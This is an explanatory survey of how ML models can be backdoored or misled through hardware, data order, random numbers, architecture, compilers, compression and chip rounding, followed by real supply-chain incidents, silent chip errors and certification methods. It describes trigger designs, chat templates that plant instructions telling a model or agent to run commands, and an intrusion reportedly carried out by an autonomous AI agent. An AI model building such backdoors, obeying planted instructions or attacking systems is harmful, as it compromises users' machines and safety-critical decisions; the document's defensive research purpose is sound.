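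A chip's designer or manufacturer can tamper more subtly. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Alexander Warnecke and colleagues added a malicious circuit to a commercial AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running neural networks. The circuit detected one particular traffic-sign model and replaced 30 of its weights (0.069%) as the chip ran it. The model then misread signs that contained a trigger. The circuit made the design only 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. The stored weights never changed, so their hash would still match the one on the model card.

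*HAMLOCK* (2025) divides a backdoor between the model and the chip. A few neurons in the model produce unusually large values when the trigger appears, and a circuit in the chip detects these values and changes the model's final scores. Neither part is a complete backdoor alone, and the paper reports that existing detectors for backdoored models missed it. The circuit increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%.

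Attestation can't reveal these circuits, because it measures software and relies on the chip to report the result. Running the same inputs on a chip from another manufacturer and comparing the answers would be a better check. This should expose either attack, but only on inputs that contain the trigger. A carmaker that re-ran a sample of its recorded pictures this way each night might discover that something was wrong, but only after a car had misread the sign.

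### A valid attestation for a bad model

Most of the failures in the earlier sections would still be possible even if none of these attacks took place, the chip was genuine, its key was secret, and the verifier could confirm exactly which program ran on which data. A TEE would correctly attest the training of a language model on 250 poisoned documents, or the fine-tuning that made GPT-4o recommend violence. A zero-knowledge proof of every training step would also be valid.

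The record would still be useful, because it establishes what the builders did. If investigators later find that a dataset was poisoned, they can identify every model whose attestation includes that dataset's hash. The builders can't claim to have used other data, and a customer can refuse any model without such a record.

But attestation shows which computation was run, not whether it was a good one. The stop-sign detector that learned to recognise junctions instead of signs could have a valid attestation for its photographs, training program and perfect test score, and the car would still fail to stop at a sign away from a junction.

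## Attack experiments on the steps between the four conditions

An attacker can make a bad model look trustworthy without forging an attestation. The sign reader's pipeline has several steps that the four conditions don't cover, and researchers have attacked each of them in experiments. Most experiments used small image classifiers, so the success rates are better evidence of what is possible than of what would happen in a large commercial system.

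### Clean data in a chosen order

Suppose the builders have a clean dataset with a valid hash, a training program with a convergence theorem, and a genuine chip. The theorem assumes that every picture is equally likely to be selected at every step. Shumailov and colleagues broke this assumption without adding, removing or altering any pictures.

A model with one weight shows why order matters. Let the losses on two pictures be w²/2 and (w − 1)²/2, so that the first picture pulls the weight towards 0 and the second towards 1. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, each step moves the weight halfway to the current picture's target. Starting from 0.5, using the first picture and then the second gives 0.25 and then 0.625, while the opposite order gives 0.75 and then 0.375. If training uses the first picture ten times in a row and then the second ten times, the weight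 ends at 0.999, almost where it would be if training had used only the second picture. Each picture was used ten times, but the expected gradient at each step differed from the gradient of the average loss, because the sampler's choice was never random.

In the experiments, the attacker saw the training data but not the model. During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), the attacker trained a small model on the same pictures. In later epochs the attacker sorted the pictures by that model's loss, for example from easiest to hardest.

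An ordinary model scored 90.5% on CIFAR-10 test pictures. When the attacker sorted whole batches without changing their contents, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. Sorting the individual pictures, so that some batches were all easy and others all hard, did much more damage. The best score in those runs was 26–31%, reached in the first epoch, before the sorting began. Afterwards the models did little better than guessing. In one run the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still 3 points lower in the hundredth.

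The weaker attack, which sorts batches, is easy to limit. When the researchers drew new batches in every epoch, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 points. On a model that classifies news articles, it had almost no effect even without this defence. Sorting individual articles lowered that model's accuracy by 25–34 points with three of the four orders tested.

Builders would notice a ruined model but could easily miss a backdoor. Training adds up the gradients of the pictures in a batch, so a batch of clean pictures can push the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch of poisoned ones. Data forging exploits the same effect. The attacker calculates the step that poisoned pictures would cause, then looks for clean pictures that cause a similar one. This goes beyond reordering, because the attacker uses some pictures repeatedly and may leave others out.

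With full access to the model, the attacker made one trigger work on 91% of test pictures, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without that access, the best success rate was 68%. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed close to normal. However, the trigger affected 30% of the picture, and success varied widely with the answer the attacker wanted the model to give. A second trigger, made of white lines, reached only 34%, compared with 10% by chance. The experiment shows that clean data can produce a backdoor, but not that a small sticker on a stop sign could trigger it.

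Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. The carmaker and the sign reader's builders could agree on a random seed. The training program would log a hash of each batch, and the carmaker could regenerate the sequence of batches and check it against the log. This takes very little computation, since nobody has to repeat the training.

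### Noise that leans one way

Randomised smoothing can produce a false certificate even if the theorem is correct, the classifier has not been tampered with and the chip is genuine. Dahiya and colleagues changed only the source of the noise, a random number generator in the Python library NumPy.

Their most effective change was to the sign of the noise. Normally about half the noise values are negative, but in the strongest setting none were, so every noisy copy of a picture was brighter than the original. A classifier may be very stable when pictures get brighter but easy to fool when they get darker. For such a classifier, the certification procedure would report a radius that is too large, because it would use only brighter copies.

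The researchers tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Among those that kept the same answer, the certified radius more than doubled for 18%, and the largest increase was 81-fold. With the 10,000 noisy copies they used, no certificate could exceed a radius of about 0.8, so the picture with the 81-fold increase must have had a true certified radius below 0.01, which is almost no proven protection.

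Attackers can often find a misleading picture even within twice the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues, who proved the smoothing theorem, tested this on another dataset. They found a misleading picture outside the certified radius 17% of the time when they searched up to 1.5 times the radius, and 53% of the time when they searched up to twice the radius.

Dahiya and colleagues report that the attack escapes 15 tests published by NIST, the US standards institute. Their detailed results support this only for milder settings and short samples. With samples of a million bits, the strongest setting failed the simplest test, which counts ones and zeros, in all 1,000 trials. A milder setting passed in about 30% of trials, and its pass rate fell noticeably only when samples exceeded 100,000 bits. The milder setting increased radii by up to 18 times and more than doubled them for 5% of pictures.

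NIST allows samples as short as 100 bits for the tests that worked best, so a builder who used the minimum length could miss the attack. Longer samples are easy to get, because one noisy copy of a 32 × 32 picture uses 3,072 random numbers of 64 bits each, or about 197,000 bits.

A failed test doesn't prove tampering, though. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, failed nearly every test in the same experiment. Another option is to test the finished noise instead of the raw bits. With 5,000 samples, this caught every version of the sign attack but missed the mildest version of a different attack, which more than doubled the radius for 4% of pictures.

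In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined how popular machine learning software generates random numbers and found no common standard. Keras, a neural network library, by default generates its random numbers from the fixed text "global_seed". TensorFlow Federated, which trains models on data held by many users, sets the seed for some of its privacy noise from the clock. Someone who knows the start time to within ten seconds has only 10 million seeds to try, and the right one lets them subtract the noise. Few of the libraries check whether their random numbers follow the intended distribution.

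Their remedy, RNGGuard, scans a library's source code for functions that depend on random numbers. While the program runs, RNGGuard can either replace unsafe generators and seeds or run statistical tests on the numbers. In ordinary training, one epoch took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds with replacement and 132 seconds with testing. In one trial, the researchers altered the function that sets a network's starting weights to draw from the wrong distribution. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct function.

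RNGGuard would probably do worse against subtle tampering, because its tests use samples of only 100 numbers and the mildest attack above went unnoticed in 5,000. With its threshold, a generator that hasn't been tampered with should set off a false warning in about one of every 100 tests. RNGGuard looks more useful for preventing careless choices than for catching a skilled attacker. A carmaker worried about false certificates could recompute some of them on its own machine with its own random numbers.

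### A backdoor in the blueprint

Retraining a supplied model from scratch leaves any backdoor in its architecture intact, even if the builders use clean data and their own hardware.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a side path to a standard image classifier, from the original picture to a later layer. The path contains only fixed functions with no weights, so training, which changes only weights, can't remove it. It outputs almost nothing for most pictures, but when a 3 × 3 checkerboard appears, it outputs very large numbers that overwhelm the rest of the network.

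Two experiments compared the architectural backdoor with two backdoors stored in the weights. In the first, all the weights were reset and the model was trained on a face-recognition dataset. The weight-based backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one survived, and the model identified everyone as the actor Will Smith when the checkerboard was present. In the second, a model for German road signs was fine-tuned on Belgian ones. One weight-based backdoor faded gradually and the other vanished after a single epoch, while the architectural backdoor still worked.

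This first version could detect only a checkerboard, and it reacted slightly to ordinary pictures, which lowered accuracy a little and made it possible for training to compensate. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed both weaknesses in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* by using simple logic gates to build detectors for any chosen trigger.

Let f(x) be the network's scores for a picture x, and let d(x) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. One version of the altered network outputs

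f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

For every training picture, d(x) is 0, so the scores, losses and gradients are the same as the clean network's. When the trigger is present, every score becomes 0 whatever the weights are. The researchers trained clean and altered networks from the same seed, and the weights were identical to the last bit. All 12 types of architectural backdoor they built worked every time without reducing accuracy. The median type needed nine extra lines of code.

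This case is particularly awkward for the four conditions. The data is clean, the convergence theorem applies as well as before, and an exact re-run of training would confirm every step. Even the hash of the weights would match that of a clean model.

People who read the code often miss the backdoor. Langford and colleagues asked 11 students and researchers to examine architectures for two minutes each, and warned them that there might be a backdoor. Participants found 37% of the backdoors and flagged harmless parts in 40% of the clean architectures. The study was tiny and allowed very little time per model, so it mainly shows that a quick look isn't enough. The researchers also tested two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard generally did better than the participants, while GPT-3.5 found nothing. Current models are far better at reading code, so automated review is probably a much stronger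 defence now.

Defenders can also check the network's structure. A backdoor's detector can survive retraining only if it has an input whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the original picture, the final scores or the output of a layer that training leaves frozen. Defenders can therefore trace where these inputs go and reject any unexplained path made only of fixed functions. They should do this on the compiled network, because source code can be misleading. One backdoor in the study used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an "x". Banning suspicious functions is less promising, since a search found 1,067 exact ways to build a basic logic gate from four ordinary operations.

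Langford and colleagues also suggest placing small trainable layers before and after the network. These layers distort the trigger before it reaches the detector, and in the team's tests they disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

### A compiler that adds a trigger

Checking a network's architecture before compilation can miss a backdoor that the compiler adds. Clifford and colleagues built ImpNet by modifying TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler, to add a trigger detector to the models it compiles. The dataset, architecture and weights all stay clean. The backdoor worked on 100% of inputs with the trigger and left the output unchanged on clean inputs.

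The trigger for pictures is a pattern of one-step brightness changes in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. Each of the patch's 300 colour values either changes or doesn't, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to search. The trigger for text is a particular series of gaps between uses of the word "and", one that never occurs in Wikipedia. In one example, a filter for harmful content approved a threat to blow up buses once the "and"s in it were spaced to match the trigger. Seven gaps of up to nine words allow only 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million, so a defender who knew the scheme could try them all.

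Most existing defences examine the training data, the weights or the answers to test inputs, none of which reveal the backdoor. The compiled program contains it, but in one language model it was only about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues consider it infeasible in general to find the backdoor there unless the inspector already knows what the attack looks like. Automated checks of the compiler's source code look for programming errors, which the code that inserts the backdoor does not contain.

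One defence is to run the model twice, adding a little noise to the input the second time. The noise destroys the trigger pattern, so a large difference between the answers suggests a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise. Comparing two copies produced by unrelated compilers would be harder to evade, because the attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way. Clifford and colleagues think that only a verifiable record of the whole compilation process would solve the problem. Until then, they advise users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers they can't verify.

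### An honest compiler and a prepared model

An unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor in a model. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which slightly changes how the results round. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally until they are compiled, after which a trigger works 100% of the time and behaviour on clean inputs stays the same. The tests covered six models, three compilers and two hardware configurations.

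The same study examined 100 real-world models and found natural triggers in 31 of them. This suggests that compilation can create weak points even when nobody planned them.

A compiler with a proof of correctness might not help, because a proof that treats the calculations as exact arithmetic does not cover rounding. A proof that the compiler preserves every rounding step would help, but such a compiler could not use many of the rearrangements that make programs fast. Anyone scanning a model for triggers should scan the compiled version, since the original may contain no working backdoor.

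Compressing the weights gives an attacker a similar opportunity. Suppose the trigger activates three weights, 0.6, 0.6 and −1.2, which together add 0 to the score for "speed limit 80". If an engineer rounds them to whole numbers, they become 1, 1 and −1, and the trigger adds 1. An attacker can train a network with many such combinations, so that the backdoor is inactive at full precision and appears after compression.

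Ma and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021. Clifford and colleagues list the attack's average success rate as 99.7%, with no loss of accuracy, though they warn that figures from different papers aren't strictly comparable. The builders of the sign reader might test the full-precision model, scan it for backdoors and publish its hash, then install a compressed copy that none of these checks covered. They should repeat the checks on the weights the car will use.

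### Two honest chips that disagree

Different types of genuine chip round their results slightly differently. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. Nvidia's A100 GPU returned 0.99999994, and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905. These differences are normally harmless, but a supplier can build a backdoor that uses them as its trigger.

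The attacker chooses one picture and adjusts the model until its two highest scores for that picture are almost equal. The attacker then makes further small changes to the weights so that, because of rounding, a different score is highest on each of two chips. The picture contains no trigger, and the model and both chips can have valid attestations.

The researchers tested three image classifiers on five Nvidia GPU configurations. The attack succeeded about 94% of the time or more for nearly every pair of configurations. The main exception was an A100 and a virtualised A100, which gave identical results for one of the networks, so the attack had no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. In a harder version, where the answer had to be wrong on one device and right on all the others, the attack succeeded between 64% and 99% of the time.

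This could mislead an investigation. If a system gives a wrong answer in use and an engineer re-runs the same file on a different GPU in the laboratory, the answer will be correct.

The attack is much less of a threat to a camera in a moving car. It depends on a particular picture, and its success fell quickly when the attacker tried to cover more than a few pictures. It tolerated changes of up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps a computer can represent, which for ordinary 32-bit numbers is less than a fiftieth of one brightness step. No camera will photograph the same sign twice with that precision. A system that receives uploaded files, such as scanned documents, is a more realistic target.

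Fine-tuning on clean data works very well as a defence. After one step, the backdoor still worked in at most 6% of cases, and after three steps in less than 1%. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the builders need new attestations and certificates. Changing the batch size was unreliable, and running the model at lower precision left 10–25% of the backdoors working.

Another option is to decline to answer when the top two scores are nearly tied. Suppose each score differs by at most δ between two chips, and the first chip gives answer A while the second gives B. Moving from the second chip to the first can raise A's score by at most δ and lower B's by at most δ, so A's lead on the first chip can't exceed 2δ. A system that declines whenever the lead is 2δ or less therefore can't give conflicting answers on these chips. Since δ is usually tiny, the system would rarely decline an ordinary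 picture. Möller and colleagues didn't test this defence, which would still need a reliable value for δ.

### The gaps in one table

| Step | Condition that seems to cover it | Assumption that fails | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data order | Verified dataset and optimisation guarantees | Every picture has the same chance of selection at each step | Regenerate the order from an agreed seed and compare it with the logged batches |
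| Random numbers | Theoretical justification | The noise follows a normal distribution | Recompute certificates with an independent generator |
| Architecture | Theoretical justification | The code matches the published design | Trace paths of fixed functions through the compiled network |
| Tampered compiler | Trusted hardware | The program computes the same function as the model | Compare the answers of copies from unrelated compilers (works only on inputs with the trigger) |
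| Honest compiler, prepared model | Trusted hardware | Changes in rounding are harmless | Scan the compiled program for triggers |
| Compression | Theoretical justification | The compressed model behaves like the original | Repeat tests and scans on the compressed weights |
| Choice of chip | Trusted hardware | Every genuine chip gives the same answer | Decline near-ties, or fine-tune and certify again |

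### How much access the attacker needs

A sceptic could object that attackers who can replace a company's compiler or random number generator could probably also steal its data or swap the whole model, so it may seem odd to worry about slightly biased noise.

This is a reasonable objection to some of the experiments. The data-ordering attacker needs control of whatever supplies the batches, the attack on smoothing needs control of the random numbers, and ImpNet needs a corrupt compiler or a precompiled model. Dahiya and colleagues accept that control of the random numbers is a strong assumption, but point out that random number generators have been compromised before. The US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness, which became part of an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products.

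The objection is much weaker against the other attacks, because the attacker never has to enter the victim's systems. An architectural backdoor only requires someone to download a file of model code, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues assume an attacker who can't run any other code on the user's machine. For the backdoors that appear after compilation, after compression or on a particular chip, the attacker only has to supply a model, and many companies routinely download models and code from strangers.

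The objection also depends on the attacker being an outsider. The builders of the sign reader choose the sampler, the generator and the compiler, so they already have all of this access.

The experiments took place in laboratories, so they don't show how often such attacks happen in practice. An attacker who faces no checks would probably choose something simpler, such as poisoning the data or handing over a different model. The more elaborate attacks become worthwhile when a customer inspects the dataset and demands an attestation, so they matter most for systems that claim to meet all four conditions.

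## Records from deployed systems: compromised components and faulty chips

Attackers outside the laboratory have mostly used simpler methods than the ones in the previous section. They usually put ordinary malware into software that AI developers install, and use it to steal passwords and access keys. Chips also make arithmetic errors without any attacker. Public records contain good examples of both, but little information about stealthy backdoors, which can't be reported until someone finds them.

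### 392 million lines of code

An AI system's software supply chain is all the software its builders rely on to collect data, train the model and run it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) mapped this chain for a typical large system. They listed the tasks involved, such as labelling data or serving a model to users, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept only projects whose real-world use was documented in a company's engineering blog, a research paper or a similar source.

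This left 48 projects, which contain 82.6 million lines of code and list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, meaning software they need in order to work. Those packages have their own dependencies, and following the whole chain gives 11,508 packages and another 309 million lines. The total is about 392 million lines, with nearly four times as much code in the dependencies as in the projects themselves.

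The count leaves out graphics drivers and the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++. But few companies would use all 48 projects, and the builders of the sign reader would need far fewer.

With this many packages, even a small risk in each one adds up. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising any given package in a year, independently of the others. The chance that they compromise at least one of the 11,508 is then 1 − 0.9999^11,508, or about 68%.

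### Four obstacles

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the usual tools for securing software work badly on trained models, for four reasons. The first concerns verifiability, an outsider's ability to check that a file is what its producer says it is. With ordinary software, anyone can compile the source code again and compare hashes. Training usually gives slightly different weights each time, so a different hash doesn't prove tampering. The exact re-runs by Srivastava and colleagues did match, though only for small models, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far when they conclude that this kind of comparison is ruled out for trained models. Even so, they sensibly advise comparing hashes for steps that always give the same result, such as preprocessing, and relying on attestation only for training.

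Versioning means that operators can record an exact combination of components and restore it later. A small fine-tuned addition to a model, for example, works properly only with the exact weights it was trained on, but package managers don't record this dependency. Operators who use a model over the internet may be unable to restore an old version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not go back to the earlier version.

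Observability means that operators can notice a change in a system's behaviour and trace it to the component that caused it. This is difficult because an AI system with a faulty component often keeps running and gives plausible but worse answers. A milder problem of this kind occurred in July 2026 in LiteLLM, a popular library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. According to LiteLLM, an update stopped a cost-saving cache from working properly for some customers. The answers were still correct, and the problem showed only in the cache statistics and the bill. Daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams that reported the problem.

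Traceability means people can list everything that went into a model, and every model that came from a given dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody had a full list of them. Attestations containing the dataset's hash would help only if everyone who trained, merged or compressed these models had published them.

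### Malicious packages

An early case involved PyTorch, a major framework for training neural networks. Its nightly test version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the standard installer installed that copy instead. According to PyTorch, people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the malicious package. It sent out SSH keys, which give access to other computers, along with environment variables and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory.

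The malware ran only when a program loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. PyTorch renamed the package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. The cloud security company Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader said they meant no harm and had deleted the data.

In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM twice. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions, which collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which specifies the exact version of each dependency, was unaffected. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also gives a figure of 434,000 affected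 software pipelines, though its text is an AI-generated summary.

Another *Security Update* from LiteLLM describes the "Mini Shai-Hulud" attack of 11 May 2026, in which attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including Mistral AI's. The name refers to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages in September 2025.

After March, LiteLLM isolated its build environments, added security checks and began signing its Docker images. But on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's account:

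1. In May, a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository. Staff removed the file but forgot to revoke the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to get a token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's code repositories.
3. The attacker stole two engineers' tokens, disabled the protection on the release system and pointed it at a malicious copy of the code.
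4. The attacker started the release with one token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to release updates faster.

LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about an hour and 45 minutes. The release was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to a Wiz figure reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

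Cesarano and Monperrus cite the March attack as a case where a compromised build system issued valid signatures, but LiteLLM says the attackers probably bypassed the build system and uploaded the packages directly. Cesarano and Monperrus's description fits the October attack much better. Requiring a signature from the build system could have stopped the March release, but the October release would have passed this check. Comparing each package with LiteLLM's official source code would probably have exposed both attacks.

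### Models and datasets that carry malware

Malware can also come with a model. Cesarano and Monperrus mention about 100 models that researchers found in February 2024 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Each could run malicious code on any computer that loaded it.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Counting these downloads as victims, as the title does, slightly overstates the result, because one person can download a model several times and a download doesn't show that the malware ran.

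These attacks used the chat template, a small program that formats a conversation into the model's input text. In the larger campaign, the template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. Running the command would unpack a program hidden at the end of the model file and give the attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The attacker uploaded the models first and changed the templates later, so anyone who inspected only the original template would have missed the instruction.

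In the other campaign, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This is the incident most like a laboratory backdoor, but the fault is in the template, where anyone can read it, rather than in the weights. The company Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, so laboratory work can give useful warning of real attacks.

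Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, reports that Hugging Face has blocked the five models. Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this doesn't measure how many models have backdoors, because the scan counted only models still online and looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes. It would not have found a backdoor in the weights.

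Datasets can carry attacks too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July that began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The intruder was then able to run code, steal credentials and reach several internal clusters. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved.

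This dataset carried an attack on the computer that processed it, not on a model trained on it. The attack used a loading program and a configuration file, so someone who checked only the examples and labels could easily have approved the dataset.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the fact that no unauthorised package went out doesn't show that the intruder couldn't have published one.

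### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip gives a wrong result without signalling an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that these errors can escape error-correcting codes. They break the hardware condition even when there is no attacker, because a chip that miscalculates can still produce a valid attestation.

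The errors are rare on any one chip but common in very large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta was using about 16,000 GPUs, so its rate was about one known event per 144,000 GPU-days, or almost 400 years of work for a single GPU. A sign reader that trains on one GPU for a day is therefore unlikely to be affected, unless that GPU is defective.

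A few defective chips cause many of the errors. In 2021, Google engineers reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines.

Ma and colleagues studied how faulty machines affect model training by pairing 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests with healthy ones and training identical models on both machines in each pair. A compiler fixed the order of operations so that healthy machines always produced identical results and any difference came from the fault. When the researchers checked individual parts of the network, 12 of the 15 machines made errors, often in bursts. The worst machine got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. The largest error in a gradient was about 5% of the gradient's size.

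The training loss hardly changed, but the weights drifted from those on the healthy machine. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as normal models. But on some machines the loss suddenly jumped during fine-tuning, and in some cases this completely ruined the weights.

The drift may be harmless, since different weights can work equally well, but it weakens two of the guarantees. The convergence theorems assume that sampled gradients are right on average, but a faulty chip can push them consistently in one direction. An honest trainer with a faulty chip would fail an exact re-run, so the auditor might suspect fraud.

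Because all 15 machines had failed tests, the study doesn't show how common such faults are. Some had passed at first and started failing only after use in training. The platform can't test a machine while a customer is using it, so a training run that lasts months may continue on a chip that has become faulty.

*TrainSDC* (2026) lists several defences, including monitoring overall training signals for anomalies, repeating selected calculations and running everything twice. It also notes that the largest errors aren't necessarily the most harmful, because some fade as training continues while smaller ones can bias later updates. Much of this research uses simulated faults, and Ma and colleagues caution that these may differ from real ones.

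### What nobody reports

A bug in the malware exposed the March attack on LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware launched new copies of Python, each of which launched the malware again, until one user's computer ran out of memory. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed the attack if the attackers had written better code. That may be too pessimistic, since LiteLLM noticed the October release in under 90 minutes, but careful attackers are surely less likely to appear in the records.

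Victims may also keep quiet. Martin notes that no organisation has publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release, despite the 49,000 downloads and the stolen credentials.

To estimate how common a type of attack is from reports, we need to know what share of cases people find and report. Five reports could mean five attacks if people report every case, or about 500 if they report 1%. For a backdoor that no practical inspection can detect, the share is close to zero. We would expect almost no reports whether there were thousands of such backdoors or none, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that they are rare.

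Real incidents are hard to compare with the research literature. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning mostly try to change a model's answers, for instance by poisoning its data or tampering with its weights. The attackers in these incidents mostly wanted credentials or control of computers. None of the reports describes altered weights, reordered batches or biased random numbers.

Attackers' motives probably explain some of this difference. The October attacker had owner-level access to LiteLLM's code for 11 days. LiteLLM passes on other companies' prompts and the models' answers, so the attacker could have tried to alter those answers. Instead, the attacker searched mainly for keys to AI services. Stolen keys are useful immediately, while a backdoor is useful only if the right model later receives the right trigger. Differences in detection probably explain some of it too, because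 using a stolen key leaves traces in logs, while a backdoor can stay inactive for years.

Stolen credentials can also let an attacker poison a model. Someone who stole a cloud key from the builders of the sign reader could replace some of the photographs before anyone computed the dataset's hash. If the builders discovered only the theft, the public record would list the stolen key but omit the poisoned model.

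## Audits, certificates and assurance cases: how the evidence is combined

A carmaker deciding whether to install the sign reader can't wait for incident reports, and many faults would never appear in them anyway. It has to decide from evidence such as test results, proofs, dataset records and attestations. There are three common ways to combine such evidence:

- An audit checks whether the builders took the required steps.
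- A certificate is a statement by an independent body that a product, person or process meets stated requirements.
- An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

These can give different results for the same system. An auditor might confirm that the builders tested the sign reader on snowy signs, and a certifier might confirm that it misread fewer than the permitted 1% of them. An assurance case would also have to argue that 1% is low enough for a car that sets its own speed. (A robustness certificate, despite its name, is a proof about one picture, and no outside body has to issue it.)

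### Why certification of aircraft software doesn't carry over

Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe argue that nobody can currently certify a learned model the way authorities certify aircraft software. Avionics must perform its function safely under all foreseeable conditions, so an estimate that it usually works isn't enough.

Engineers meet this standard by working down from requirements to a design and then to code, testing each level against the one it came from. They must also be able to explain why each line of code is there, but nobody can do this for a network's weights. Testing every line of the program that runs the network doesn't help much, because processing a single picture might execute them all.

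Robustness proofs don't fill this gap, partly because the proved accuracy can be very low. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe cite 35.42%, whereas engineers of critical systems expect something like 99.999%. They would accept only methods that always settle the question and never rely on chance. This rules out randomised smoothing and leaves formal verification, which they thought could not handle networks with millions of weights. The 2026 verification competition showed that this was too pessimistic, but proofs about small changes to an image still don't cover all foreseeable road situations.

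They also object that machine learning isn't deterministic, meaning it doesn't always give the same result. This applies mainly to training, because the finished weights are fixed and engineers can usually make a given chip compute the same answer from them every time. However, a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a deterministic sign reader that misreads an image of a snowy sign will misread that image every time.

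The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean have proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute. The builders examine and freeze the dataset, train a model on it until the results are satisfactory, and then freeze the model. This gives an assessor something definite to check at each step. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe object that the method does not account for changes in the data after release, and they recommend audits as the practical step for now.

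An audit is easier because it is essentially a checklist. One of their examples is whether the system has a process for tracking the model's performance in use. An auditor can answer this by looking at documents and talking to staff, but the answer could be "yes" even if nobody looks at the tracking results. Other checklists contain requirements that an auditor can test. An example in the one proposed by the German company TÜV is that a model should take no more than 15% of the information for its decision from the background of a picture. The stop-sign detector that learned to recognise junctions would probably fail this requirement, despite its perfect test score.

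### Certifying by statistical test

Some certifiers reply that they can certify learned models if they claim less. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure developed by the certification company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz. The procedure covers only low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer.

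This restriction makes the problem much easier. The error rate has a clear meaning, and the bound from the held-out test examples limits it if future inputs come from the same source. The certifier doesn't have to explain any individual weight. Winter and colleagues prefer to call neural networks "glass boxes" because anyone can reproduce every calculation inside them, although no human can follow how all the calculations interact.

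Their catalogue of checks covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It also lists common mistakes, and an outside examiner is probably most useful for catching these. One is copying rare examples before splitting the data into training and test sets. Suppose the sign reader's builders include each snowy photograph five times, to give it more weight in training, and then put a random fifth of all the pictures in the test set. The chance that a snowy test picture's four duplicates are all in the test set too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model has therefore trained on copies of 99.84% of the snowy test pictures, and its accuracy on them mostly measures memory.

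A performance requirement can mislead too. If 1% of signs are stop signs, a model that never answers "stop" can still be 99% accurate.

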